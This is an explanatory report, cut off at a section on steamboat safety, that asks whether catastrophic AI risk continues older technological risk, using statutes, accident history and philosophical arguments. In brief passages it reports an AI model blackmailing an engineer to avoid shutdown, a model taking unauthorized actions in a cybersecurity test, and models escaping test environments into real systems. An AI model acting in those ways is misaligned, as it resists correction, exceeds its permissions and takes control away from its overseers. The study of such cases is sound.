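# Catastrophic AI risk as a continuation of older technological risk

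## What is claimed about powerful AI, and how large a loss counts as catastrophic

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence contributes to harm on a very large scale, through a breakdown, deliberate abuse, or a system pursuing goals its makers did not want. The subject belongs partly to computer science and partly to an older study of disasters, since ships, steam boilers, chemical works and nuclear reactors also killed people in ways their inventors had not planned. People disagree about how much of that older experience applies to AI. They also disagree about the size of the loss, and different sides often use "catastrophe" to mean losses of very different sizes.

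In September 2026, an interviewer on NBC's *Meet the Press* asked Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, whether AI could end humanity. Gates replied that the technology was "certainly powerful enough to drive events that, you know, cause a billion deaths" (IANS, *AI could cause billion deaths*, 2026). He granted that it is "pretty hard to get to 100%", and located the danger in "people with ill intent using the latest AI tools". Scribner's *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"* (2026) introduced these remarks as a warning that AI could wipe out humanity, but the loss Gates described is about an eighth of the people now alive.

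Two days after the broadcast, Gates went further in one respect, telling Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* that AI can already help a bioterrorist kill hundreds of millions. Osmonbekov (2026) explains the reasoning in *'A billion deaths'*. Designing a pathogen worse than smallpox once took the resources of a state, but a small group could now do it with AI. Gates ranked this danger above the longer-term danger of AI escaping human control, and said that it makes nuclear weapons "look like nothing". These claims are about what AI could be used to do, and "powerful enough" includes no estimate of how likely anyone is to do it.

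The usual reply is that ships, boilers and reactors were dangerous too. In 1865 the boilers of the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* exploded and more than a thousand people died, but nobody now thinks of steam as a threat to civilization. In Fortune's *A dead French philosopher who lived through World War II* (2026), the media researcher Shahnaz Bashir paired Gates's sentence with the philosopher Paul Virilio's remark that to invent the ship is to invent the shipwreck. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made the reply more general in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which transformed the world and were still "normal", and they objected to treating it as something like a separate species. Gates used a similar image on *Meet the Press*, calling AI "an intelligent species"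 that would soon be far smarter than its makers.

This reply, the continuity argument, holds that AI risk extends the older history of technological risk. The argument need not be reassuring. An essay on The Roots of Progress, a blog about technology and its history, says that AI has risks, as almost any new technology does, and asks readers to imagine AI in charge of planes, cargo ships and power plants. It concludes that safety work should start before a technology arrives. Todd Blanche, the US attorney general, drew a different conclusion in the week of Gates's interview. IANS reported that Blanche said existing criminal and civil law covers people and companies who commit crimes with AI, and warned that new rules could cause the United States to lose its lead.

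Gates was talking about people who mean to kill, but the reply to his claim uses the *Sultana*, whose owners did not mean to kill anyone. A comparison with shipwrecks may still be useful, but deliberate and unintended harm have different causes, which need separate names.

### Accident, misuse, misalignment, agent

An *accident* is harm that nobody intended, whether it comes from the system or from how people used it, as when software steering a cargo ship misjudges a channel and runs the vessel aground. *Misuse* is harm that a person intends and uses the system to cause, as when criminals run a data-extortion campaign with AI. *Misalignment* is an AI system acting against the intent of its developer or user. For example, in a safety test at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, an AI system blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over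 many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools. An agent told to arrange a trip might search the fares, fill in the forms and pay. The extortion and the blackmail are real cases from Bashir's essay in Fortune, which puts both under Virilio's broad heading of "accidents", though neither is an accident under the narrower definition used here.

The boundaries between the first three categories are blurred. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorts risks by intent into accident and misuse. A misaligned agent's act counts as unintentional under this scheme because no person wanted it. The distinction matters because the countermeasures differ. Chin lists customer identity checks and better security around the model as measures against misuse, and clearer accountability and analysis of what caused past failures as measures against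 unintended harm.

Chin's second distinction, which bears more directly on the comparison with ships, is between harm a model does by failing at something people want and harm it does by succeeding at something they do not want. A better model would have avoided the first kind, such as the cargo ship running onto the rocks, but it would make the second kind worse, such as by giving more help with a weapon. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the related point that misuse can begin with a system working exactly as its designers intended. Most of the famous engineering disasters were failures. The rules that followed the *Titanic*, such as lifeboat places for everyone aboard, dealt with a ship that sank, and rules of that kind do not stop someone from misusing a machine that works. Gates's claim is therefore better compared with the history of weapons,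 which is less reassuring than that of passenger shipping.

As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems work as agents, alone or in teams. They finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. They can also break into computer networks. Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model in April 2026 for that reason, according to Osmonbekov, and later halted some training after Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a British government cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused training twice in under three months, the second time to find out how to stop agents from acting outside the limits its researchers had set. Gates nonetheless thinks that AI cannot yet seize computers and resist being switched off. He fears biological uses of AI most. Chin wrote in September 2025 that there were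 still no credible claims of AI models suggesting previously unknown routes to a biological weapon. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the danger Gates fears would arise even if AI only guided a small group along a route that states already know.

### What the law means by a catastrophe

The most exact definitions of an AI catastrophe are in statutes, and the losses in them are small. California enacted Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. It covers *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The text stands in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. There, "catastrophic risk" means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on such a model, or its storage, use or release, will "materially contribute"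 to either of two losses:

- more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt; or
- property damage or loss above $1 billion, whether the property is tangible or intangible.

The loss must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things: gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acts without meaningful human oversight, either in a cyberattack or in conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it; or escapes the control of its developer or user.

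The act excludes three kinds of risk. The first comes from information that anyone could find, in much the same form, somewhere other than in a foundation model (a broadly trained model of the kind the act regulates). The second comes from lawful activity of the federal government. The third comes from harm done by a model together with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

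SB 53's definition includes helping with a weapon, which is misuse, and escaping control, which is close to misalignment, but it doesn't seem to include simple accidents. Suppose a frontier model steering a ferry makes an accidental navigation error and two hundred passengers drown. Nobody built a weapon, the model didn't escape control, and such an error is neither murder nor assault. On a plain reading, the closest AI equivalent of a shipwreck would not be a catastrophe under SB 53, however many people it killed.

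New York adopted the same definition after first passing a different one. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, used the term "critical harm" and defined it as 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk", with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, the same three kinds of conduct and the same exclusions. A separate section provides that a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage to property, so a stock market drop cannot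 by itself meet the $1 billion threshold.

California had also lowered its threshold. One California State Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier draft of SB 53 that set it at more than 100 people, and another Assembly analysis, from September 2025, gives it as 50. Legislators were choosing when a company must start publishing a safety framework, assessing its models against it, and reporting, and the change didn't reflect a discovery about AI. A low number makes sense for that purpose, because a regulator wants to hear about a dangerous failure while it is still small. Both acts set a lower threshold still for a "critical safety incident", which a company must report. One bodily injury from a loss of control qualifies, as does a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test and in a way that materially raises the risk, even if nobody is harmed.

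### A ladder of losses

Scholars of global risk set the threshold much higher. In the introduction to their 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković set two markers and deliberately left the range between them vague. A disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage would not qualify as a global catastrophe. One with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would, even if some part of the world escaped it. Their lower marker is 200 times the statutory number of casualties and ten times the statutory sum of money, so an event could far exceed both legal thresholds and still clearly not count as a global catastrophe under their definition.

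Chin sets the threshold slightly lower, at several million deaths, and also counts severe disruption of the world's social and political order. This report uses *global catastrophe* to mean the loss of ten million lives or comparable worldwide damage. A *shipwreck-scale loss* may be terrible, but it falls on a limited group and leaves society able to investigate, learn and rebuild.

The losses range from 50 to several billion deaths, too wide a range for an ordinary scale, so the table below gives each as a power of ten. A difference of one in the third column means ten times as many deaths. The last column gives the equivalent number of *Titanic* sinkings, at 1,500 deaths each.

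| Loss or threshold | Deaths | Power of ten | *Titanics* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory line, California and New York | more than 50, counting serious injuries | 1.7 | 0.03 |
| *Titanic*, 1912 | about 1,500 | 3.2 | 1 |
| Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | 3,787 certified; estimates of 15,000 or more | 3.6 to 4.2 | 2.5 to 10 |
| *Doña Paz* ferry, 1987 | about 4,400 | 3.6 | 3 |
| Banqiao dam, 1975 | 26,000 to 240,000 | 4.4 to 5.4 | 17 to 160 |
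| Covid-19 | 7 million reported; 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 | 6.8 to 7.2 | 4,700 to 9,900 |
| Global catastrophe | 10 million | 7.0 | 6,700 |
| Gates's figure | 1 billion | 9.0 | 670,000 |
| Everyone alive | about 8.3 billion | 9.9 | 5.5 million |

Some of these figures are more certain than others. The British and American inquiries into the *Titanic* closely agreed, at 1,490 and 1,517 dead. The *Doña Paz*, a Philippine ferry that collided with an oil tanker, had about 1,500 passengers on its manifest but carried far more, so the toll of roughly 4,400 is a later reconstruction. In Bhopal, India, a pesticide plant leaked methyl isocyanate over the city at night. The state government certified 3,787 deaths, other estimates are several times higher, and the official count of injuries passed half a million. Serious injuries count alongside deaths under the American statutes,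 so Bhopal ranks higher by that measure.

Death toll estimates vary most widely for Banqiao, a dam in the Chinese province of Henan that collapsed after a typhoon, along with about sixty others. The low figure is roughly the number who drowned, and the high ones add those who later died of hunger and disease. Governments reported about 7 million Covid-19 deaths to the World Health Organization. The organization's own estimate, which compares all deaths with the number expected in normal times, is about twice that for the first two years alone.

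Ten million deaths is about 6,700 times the death toll of the *Titanic*, and a billion is about 670,000 times. If a disaster the size of the *Titanic* happened every day, it would take about eighteen years to reach ten million deaths and more than 1,800 years to reach a billion.

Covid-19 is the only event in the table to reach the threshold for a global catastrophe, but it is weak evidence for either side because its origin is still in dispute and may have had nothing to do with technology. Banqiao, the worst undoubted engineering failure, killed about a fortieth of Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold of ten million, even on the highest estimate. Deliberate killing has passed that threshold, and the Second World War is a better comparison for a claim about people with ill intent. It killed some 70 to 85 million people, many of them through famine and disease. Gates's figure of a billion is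 still twelve to fourteen times as high.

At the bottom of the table, the legal meaning of "catastrophic" differs from the everyday one. By size alone, the loss of the *Titanic* was thirty times the statutory threshold, the loss of the *Doña Paz* was nearly ninety times the threshold, and the crash of one full airliner would exceed it. A company that reports a "catastrophic risk" to California may mean an event that, in another industry, would lead the news for a week and then be left to an accident inquiry.

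The largest loss people mean by catastrophe is human extinction. The psychologist Steven Pinker reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) that the blogger Scott Alexander has put the probability of AI causing it at between one in five and one in three. Alexander co-wrote the forecast "AI 2027". In one of its endings, an AI releases a dozen biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. Pinker has been sceptical of such scenarios since 2018, and his essay's subtitle separates "AI safety" from "AI doom".

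Suppose a compliance officer writes in a company's filing that its model poses a catastrophic risk, and a reader of Pinker says that catastrophic AI risk is a fantasy. They could both be right if the officer means fifty casualties and the reader means the death of everyone. The same ambiguity can make evidence for one claim look like evidence for the other. An AI-assisted attack that killed sixty people would show that AI can cause a catastrophe in the California sense, but it would barely change Alexander's odds. The quickest way to find out whether two people disagree is to ask each of them for a number of deaths or a sum of money, and then for a probability.

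### Whether anyone recovers

The size of a loss does not determine whether people can recover from it. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to recover or to steer its own future. Chin, following earlier writers, defines existential risk as a threat to destroy humanity's long-term potential, and treats it as a subset of catastrophic risk. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the idea into three endpoints. Extinction means that every human has died. Irreversible collapse means that people may survive but have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilization. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost all real influence over where civilization goes and any realistic means of regaining it.

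Only extinction can be ranked by number of deaths, and it comes at the very top. Disempowerment might involve no deaths at all, so it could score zero *Titanics* and still be worse than anything else in the table. In Sienicki and Sienicki's account, it could happen gradually as people hand more and more decisions to AI systems, and it could coexist with survival and even prosperity. Handing over decisions is not enough by itself, since people may keep the right to take them back. The loss becomes existential when they no longer have a workable way to do so.

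Gates's figure of a billion deaths is the reverse case. If a billion people died today, about 7.3 billion would remain, roughly as many as were alive in 2014. More might die afterward if the dead included most of the people who run power grids, grow food or make medicines. On the number alone, this would be by far the largest disaster in history, but it would not be existential. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who goes further and predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail among people who live far apart and in very different conditions. Gates concedes the same point in an aside about the difficulty of reaching 100%.

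Recoverability is also harder to establish than the size of a loss. Survivors can roughly count the dead, though estimates for Banqiao and Bhopal vary widely. They could not tell a collapse that will last three centuries from a permanent one. A claim of existential catastrophe therefore contains two forecasts, one about the damage and one about everything people might do afterwards, and the second needs its own evidence.

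## Stating the argument that AI risk continues older risk

Someone who says that AI is dangerous in the way ships and boilers were dangerous could mean any of three things.

- *The cause claim*: AI does harm for the same reasons as earlier machines. Parts fail, operators misjudge, owners hurry, and some people want to hurt others.
- *The size claim*: losses from AI will stay within the range that earlier technologies have produced.
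- *The remedy claim*: whatever made earlier machines tolerably safe, such as inspection, liability and the study of past accidents, will do the same for AI.

People often argue for the cause claim and then assume the other two, which do not follow from it. The same cause can do very different amounts of harm. A dropped match can burn a haystack or, in a dry and windy summer, a town. Similar causes can also need different remedies. Smallpox and HIV are both viruses, and both have killed tens of millions of people or more, but vaccination wiped out smallpox while decades of trials failed to produce a vaccine for HIV. A remedy can also work for different causes, as a lifeboat is as useful in a fire as in a collision. The remedy claim depends partly on the size claim, because people can learn from an accident only if enough of them and their institutions survive it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who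 call AI a normal technology, mainly defend the remedy claim.

The best-developed versions of the argument that AI risk continues older risk come from a theorist of speed, a mathematician, a sociologist and several philosophers, and most of these writers meant it as a warning.

### Every invention has its own accident

Paul Virilio, a French writer on architecture, speed and war, was eleven when American bombers aiming for the port of Nantes hit the city centre instead. The two raids killed about 1,400 people, according to Fortune. He later turned to the failures of peacetime machines, writing in *Pure War* (1983) that "every technology produces, provokes, programs a specific accident." Airplanes and highways brought plane crashes and three-hundred-car pile-ups. *Inventing the Shipwreck*, by the historian Zachary Loeb in Real Life, collects several versions of Virilio's idea.

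The argument behind these slogans is that a particular kind of failure cannot happen until something exists that can fail in that way. Every invention can fail in some way that nothing before it could, so every invention, including AI, adds at least one new kind of accident. This is hard to dispute, partly because it is nearly true by definition.

Virilio also distinguished accidents by how far their damage spreads. A *local* accident, such as a fatal car crash, affects one place and a few families. A *general* accident is one "that immediately affects the entire world". He thought that faster and more closely connected machines were moving the world from local accidents towards general ones.

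He also used the word "integral" for accidents of connected systems, and its meaning shifted. Interviewed by Dumoucel in *Paul Virilio*, he defined integral accidents as those that trigger other accidents, such as a stock-market crash. Fabbri's obituary, *Paul Virilio, 1932–2018*, lists as examples the Seveso chemical leak of 1976, Chernobyl, Fukushima and the destruction of the Twin Towers. But the Seveso leak, which sent a cloud of dioxin over towns north of Milan, killed nobody at the time. The attack on the towers was deliberate, so it counts as misuse under the narrower definitions. Virilio called the hijacked airliner a "weapon by destination", like a bottle that someone picks up to kill with.

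An accident can therefore be general in Virilio's sense and still do little harm. On October 4, 2021, a configuration change took Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp offline for about six hours. Loeb opens with this outage, which reached more of the world at once than Chernobyl did but was only a nuisance for most users. In the "Flash Crash" of May 6, 2010, automated trading helped to drive American share prices down by about nine percent within minutes, and they regained most of the loss the same afternoon. *Accidentology*, a critical survey of Virilio's work, treats that crash as an early sign of the integral accident. Virilio often wrote as if an accident's reach determined how much damage it did.

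Shahnaz Bashir's article of November 2026 applies three of Virilio's ideas to AI: new technologies bring new accidents, speed takes away the time to think, and globally connected systems can fail everywhere at once. Besides the blackmail and extortion cases, Bashir cites tests in which AI models got out of their test environments and into organizations' real systems. These cases are good evidence that AI has brought new kinds of failure, but the harm in each fell on a limited group, so they are poor evidence for Gates's figure of a billion deaths, which Fortune prints a few lines below them.

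The main objection to using Virilio's thesis as a forecast is that it gives neither the size nor the probability of an accident. The bicycle brought the bicycle crash just as surely as the reactor brought the meltdown, but an insurer who knew only that could not set a premium for either. *Accidentology* criticizes Virilio more broadly for preferring suggestion to qualification and says that he "eschews empirical elaboration". A defender could answer that he wanted people to look for accidents before they happened (he proposed a Museum of the Accident) and never offered to measure them. That is fair, but it means he supports only the cause claim.

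His position on remedies is unclear. Bashir reads him as believing that people can contain unavoidable failures by watching carefully. But he himself told Dumoucel that he disagreed with the precautionary principle, because no "measures of caution" are adequate when the danger is to all of humanity.

### A planet with no room left

Two decades before Virilio's first book on speed, the mathematician John von Neumann gave a reason why the effects of technology might stop being local, in *Can we survive technology?* (1955). Von Neumann had worked on the hydrogen bomb and early computers, and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission. His argument has four premises.

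1. Industrial progress speeds up large operations. Human habits and reaction times hardly change, so people have mostly used the extra speed to act over larger areas, rather than to finish the same job sooner.
2. From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth there was always more territory to expand into, and this expansion absorbed the tensions that new machines created.
3. The earth is finite, and the newest techniques have effects on the scale of the earth itself.
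4. Useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can keep the useful ones and forbid the rest.

He concluded that the danger is "intrinsic" to technological power, and that neither further expansion nor a ban on selected inventions will remove it.

Much of his evidence was military. He wrote that by 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to survive a serious defeat, and that only Russia had enough space to do so. He also took examples from the climate. Carbon dioxide from coal and oil, he wrote, might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. That warming would be an unintended side effect of ordinary industry that already reached everyone. Dust from Krakatoa's 1883 eruption stayed in the stratosphere for about three years, and if it had stayed for fifteen it might have cooled the earth by six degrees.

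Von Neumann based his premise about useful and harmful techniques on his experience of military secrecy. He thought that officials who tried to keep dangerous science apart from open science succeeded for perhaps half a decade at a time, and he wrote that it is never possible "to separate the lions from the lambs". That claim is probably too strong. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer without giving up refrigeration. But those gases had close substitutes and no military advantage, and von Neumann had said that the military value of a forbidden technique is what tempts countries to break a ban. AI looks more like the techniques he had in mind than like the refrigerants, because the same skill at finding flaws in software helps both the people who repair it and the people who break into it.

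His forecasts were mixed. He expected that energy might be free within a few decades, "just like the unmetered air", and that governments would be controlling the climate. He wondered whether there would be a major war before 1980. He also warned that most first guesses about the consequences of technology turn out wrong, as several of his did.

Von Neumann accepts the cause claim completely. He sees nuclear energy, automation and climate control as more of what industry had been producing since the steam engine. He uses that continuity to argue against the size claim. He reasons that distance used to limit the damage, but technology has grown until its effects can span the earth, so the range of past losses is no guide to the range of future ones. The inference is sound, but it shows only that one limit has gone. An effect can reach the whole earth and still be mild, as the Facebook outage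 was, and other limits may remain. He is pessimistic about any comprehensive remedy and recommends "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

### Accidents that good management may not prevent

Von Neumann said that the crisis he described did not come from "accidental events or human errors". The American sociologist Charles Perrow started from such events and errors, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979.

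The pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed. Pressure rose in the reactor and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then it stuck open and cooling water drained away. A light in the control room went off when the valve was signaled to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. They also took a reading from another instrument to mean that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but little radiation escaped. Each fault was ordinary, and the plant had a backup for most of them.

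Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), drew a general argument from cases like this.

1. Every component and every operator fails sometimes.
2. Some systems have *interactive complexity*: their parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and that operators cannot work out in time.
3. Some systems are also *tightly coupled*: one step follows another so fast, and with so little slack, that nobody can step in before a fault spreads.
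4. Extra safeguards add parts and connections, and so add complexity. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped to produce the meltdown.

In a system with both properties, then, small failures will eventually combine into an accident that nobody could have prevented by being more careful. Such accidents are "normal" in the sense that they result from the character of the system, though they may be very rare.

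The best-known reply came from Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues, who studied organizations that do dangerous work and have good safety records: American air traffic control, aircraft carriers, power grids and firefighting teams. They argued that such *high-reliability organizations* avoid system accidents because of how their staff behave. Staff worry constantly about failure, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations, prepare to recover from surprises, and let experience outrank seniority in an emergency. If they are right, Perrow's conclusion is too pessimistic, and a company could learn to run AI agents safely.

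It is hard to see what evidence would decide between the two schools. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) ask whether a plane crash proves Perrow right or whether the long decline in crashes proves his critics right. They find fault with both schools. Perrow classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, but airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident. He put manufacturing at the safer end of his chart, but refineries and chemical plants have bad safety records. Perrow had admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred some of these ratings from how often each industry had accidents, which would make the theory partly circular.

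The critics' examples have a similar flaw. Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because engineers deliberately made it loosely coupled. The engineers divided the sky into sectors with controlled handovers and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake before it matters. The aircraft carriers also had slack, at least in peacetime, when the researchers visited. So the organizations had not shown that good habits can make a tightly coupled system safe, because their systems were not tightly coupled.

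This criticism is the most useful part of the dispute for judging AI because it implies that engineers choose how tightly a system is coupled. A company can let one AI agent pass instructions to the next within milliseconds, or it can require a person to approve any step that moves money or changes a live system. Leveson and colleagues also think that redundancy, or adding backups, is among the least effective and most expensive ways to make something safe. Removing the hazard works better. For example, if an agent doesn't need the payroll system's password, its developers can choose not to provide it.

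Perrow's theory strongly supports the cause claim for any AI system that is in fact complex and tightly coupled. It doesn't support the size claim, because those two properties affect only how likely an accident is. As Leveson and colleagues put it, the question has to be "likelihood of what?" A bakery may be as complex as a refinery, but an accident there would do less damage. How much an AI failure could destroy depends on what the system can do and what people have connected it to. The sociologists disagree about remedies.

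### Drawing from the urn

Virilio, von Neumann and Perrow wrote about machines that existed or soon would, while Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is about inventions in general, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Bostrom compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. White balls are beneficial, and grey ones do some harm as well as good. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has drawn many white and grey balls but no black one, and it cannot put a ball back.

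Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. "Devastation" means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Fifteen percent is now about 1.25 billion people, so Gates's billion would not quite meet the threshold for deaths. Bostrom thinks the danger lies in a default condition with three parts: states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing something illegal, there is no effective government above the states, and people's motives vary as widely as they do today, so a few people would destroy everything if they could.

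He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could be ruinous.

| Type | How the devastation comes about | Bostrom's label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The technology has a hidden danger, and people set it off without meaning to | "surprising strangelets" |
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few individuals or small groups can cause it | "easy nukes" |
| 2a | Powerful actors can cause it and have an incentive to do so | "safe first strike" |
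| 2b | Very many actors each do a little damage, and the total is ruinous | "worse global warming" |

"Easy nukes" comes from a thought experiment in which Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had found in the 1930s that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some metal, some glass and a battery. Nothing that people knew beforehand ruled this out. As it happens, an atomic bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which only a state can readily produce. Bostrom attributes the survival of cities to that luck rather than to anyone's wisdom. Gates's fear that a small group could use AI to design a pathogen is of the same type.

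The argument has three premises. First, people keep inventing by much the same process as before. Second, nobody can tell in advance how destructive an invention will be. Third, some possible inventions may be ruinous in the world's present condition. The conclusion is that if people continue long enough without changing that condition, they should expect to invent one. Bostrom regards the third premise as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

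The urn is persuasive because a clean record fits it easily. If one ball in a thousand were black, a civilization that had drawn five hundred would still have had about a 61 percent chance of never meeting it. But research differs from drawing balls from an urn, because people choose what to work on and one invention can counter another, as a vaccine counters a virus. Many draws also make a black ball likely only if the urn contains one and the chance of drawing it doesn't shrink too fast. Bostrom's remedies deserve as much suspicion as his premises. The measures he considers include effective world government and policing good enough to stop almost any individual, and he acknowledges that those powers could themselves lead to tyranny.

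Bostrom accepts the most general form of the cause claim, that people keep inventing as they always have. He concludes from it that the size claim is unreliable and that the usual remedies, which involve waiting for something to go wrong, could come too late.

### When safety work delays the fall

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) reach a more perverse conclusion in *AI safety*. They think Bostrom and others have overlooked how safety and power interact. They ask the reader to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall at some point. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk will not prevent the fall but will let her climb higher first, so that she dies instead of breaking an ankle.

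Applied to AI, the argument has four premises.

1. *Certain failure*: a safety failure will occur at some point.
2. *Getting worse*: the more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. *Comparison*: safety work raises the power that AI is expected to have reached when it first fails.
4. *Common decency*: people should not do what they expect to make things worse.

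It follows that people should not do such safety work. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, and invite readers who find the conclusion repugnant to decide which premise to drop. By "failure" they mean an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, a thousandth of the threshold for a global catastrophe. The premise that failure is certain is therefore easier to believe than it first sounds, because it does not require certainty about extinction.

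The conclusion depends heavily on failure being certain, as an invented example shows. Suppose that damage grows with the square of power, and that AI would fail at a power of 4 without safety work and at 10 with it. Safety work then raises the damage from a failure from 16 to 100. But if it also lowers the chance that AI ever fails from 100 percent to less than 16 percent, it reduces the expected damage. Whether safety work can lower the chance that far is an empirical question about AI, and the climber analogy provides no evidence on it.

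Cappelen and colleagues consider three strategies of reply. *Optimists* deny that failure is certain and expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. The philosophers answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, which they call bottlenecking. They add that safety gets steeply harder to improve as it nears perfection, just as the centre of a dartboard is harder to hit than the board, while causing damage takes no such precision. They also argue that if AI supplies the protection, the balance between protection and harm will fluctuate, so a brief lapse at a late stage could be ruinous. These difficulties are serious, but they show only that failure is hard to rule out, not that it is certain.

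*Mitigators* accept that there will be a fall and try to soften it, with nets under the climber or limits on what a failing AI system can reach. If they succeed, more power at the first failure need not mean a worse result. Cappelen and colleagues reply that undoing widespread damage is usually harder than causing it, and that mitigation can also change when failures happen. Even if the average date stays the same, spreading the dates out raises the average damage when damage grows faster than power. With the squared rule, a certain failure at a power of 5 does 25 units of damage, while an even chance of failing at 1 or at 9 does 41 on average. Cappelen and colleagues allow an exception for measures like handles fixed to the rock, which make the climb easier and also give the climber something to grab on the way down. Such a measure might be worth having even if she climbs higher.

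*Holists* object to looking only at the first failure. In the philosophers' example, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. If it is saved, the first successful attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but saving it is still obviously right because total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000. Cappelen and colleagues agree about the village, but say that AI differs because the later disasters are uncertain and an early one might lead people to protect themselves against them.

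Other holists expect people to learn from a failure. The philosophers respond that if refusing chalk is right for one climb, it is right for every climb. This reply seems weak, because learning makes the next climb different from the last. The philosophers admit in a note that they have no conclusive argument against someone who thinks that one frightening enough fall would end all climbing.

In a comment on LessWrong's page for *AI safety*, a reader objected that many worried people mainly want a halt to development, a measure that the chalk story fits badly. If a halt held, AI would not gain power before its first failure, so the comparison premise would be false for that measure. Cappelen and colleagues can accept this, and they list a ban on some kinds of AI research among the possible consequences of their view. Their argument is strongest against safety measures that make a system acceptable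 enough to sell and scale up.

Cappelen and colleagues accept the cause claim, assuming that people will make mistakes with AI as they have with everything else, but they dispute the remedy claim. They see no objection to sterilizing surgical instruments or using checklists for aircraft maintenance, since neither obviously makes the next failure larger. They concede that checklists may have helped to bring in bigger airplanes and deadlier crashes, but they judge the benefits of air travel to be far greater. They would worry more if engineers were working towards a vehicle that carried millions of people.

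### A long run of survivable accidents

In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues ask whether the damage has any limit. Once a climber is high enough for a fall to be fatal, climbing another ten feet adds no risk, so the danger of climbing has a maximum. They doubt that the danger from AI has one. Past accidents help less with this question than people on either side tend to assume.

In a simple hypothetical case, each tenfold increase in a technology's power makes its worst accident ten times as deadly. The first four accidents kill 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 people, and society recovers each time. There may be a cap of 100,000 deaths per accident, however powerful the technology becomes, or there may be no cap, in which case three more increases would bring the toll to ten million. The first four accidents are equally likely either way, so they don't change the odds that a cap exists. Someone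 who thought a cap twice as likely as not before the first accident should think the same after the fourth.

Real history is less tidy, and one feature of it seems to favour a ceiling but has other possible explanations. Technology has become far more powerful since 1975, yet no engineering failure since then has killed as many people as Banqiao. The deadliest aviation accident is still the 1977 collision of two jumbo jets on Tenerife, which killed 583, although airlines now carry several times as many passengers. Better safety would produce the same pattern without a ceiling. The delay that Cappelen and colleagues describe, in which safeguards prevent the moderate failures and leave a larger one for later, would also produce it for a while.

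People can sometimes tell from how a disaster kills that its death toll has a limit. The *Titanic* left its last port with about 2,200 people aboard, and people could see without studying past shipwrecks that its sinking could not drown many more than that. A burst dam can drown only people downstream. An epidemic has no such limit while the infection can still spread to new hosts.

For AI, a ceiling could come from a limit on how powerful the systems become. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, examines four ways humanity might survive AI, two of which are plateaus of this sort. A ceiling could also come from a limit on how much a failing or hostile system can reach. That limit depends partly on whether the system, unlike a boiler, pursues its own goals and works around obstacles.

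Von Neumann ended his essay with what he called the most hopeful answer available, that humanity "seems to have a congenital ability to come through" such tests. But by his own account, people passed the earlier tests while the planet still had room to absorb the consequences.

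## Checking how older technologies were made safe

To judge whether inspection, liability and the study of accidents can make AI tolerably safe, it helps to know how well they worked on older technologies. American steamboats are a good test because Congress passed a weak law about their boilers and later a strong one, and economic historians have estimated deaths per mile travelled before and after each.

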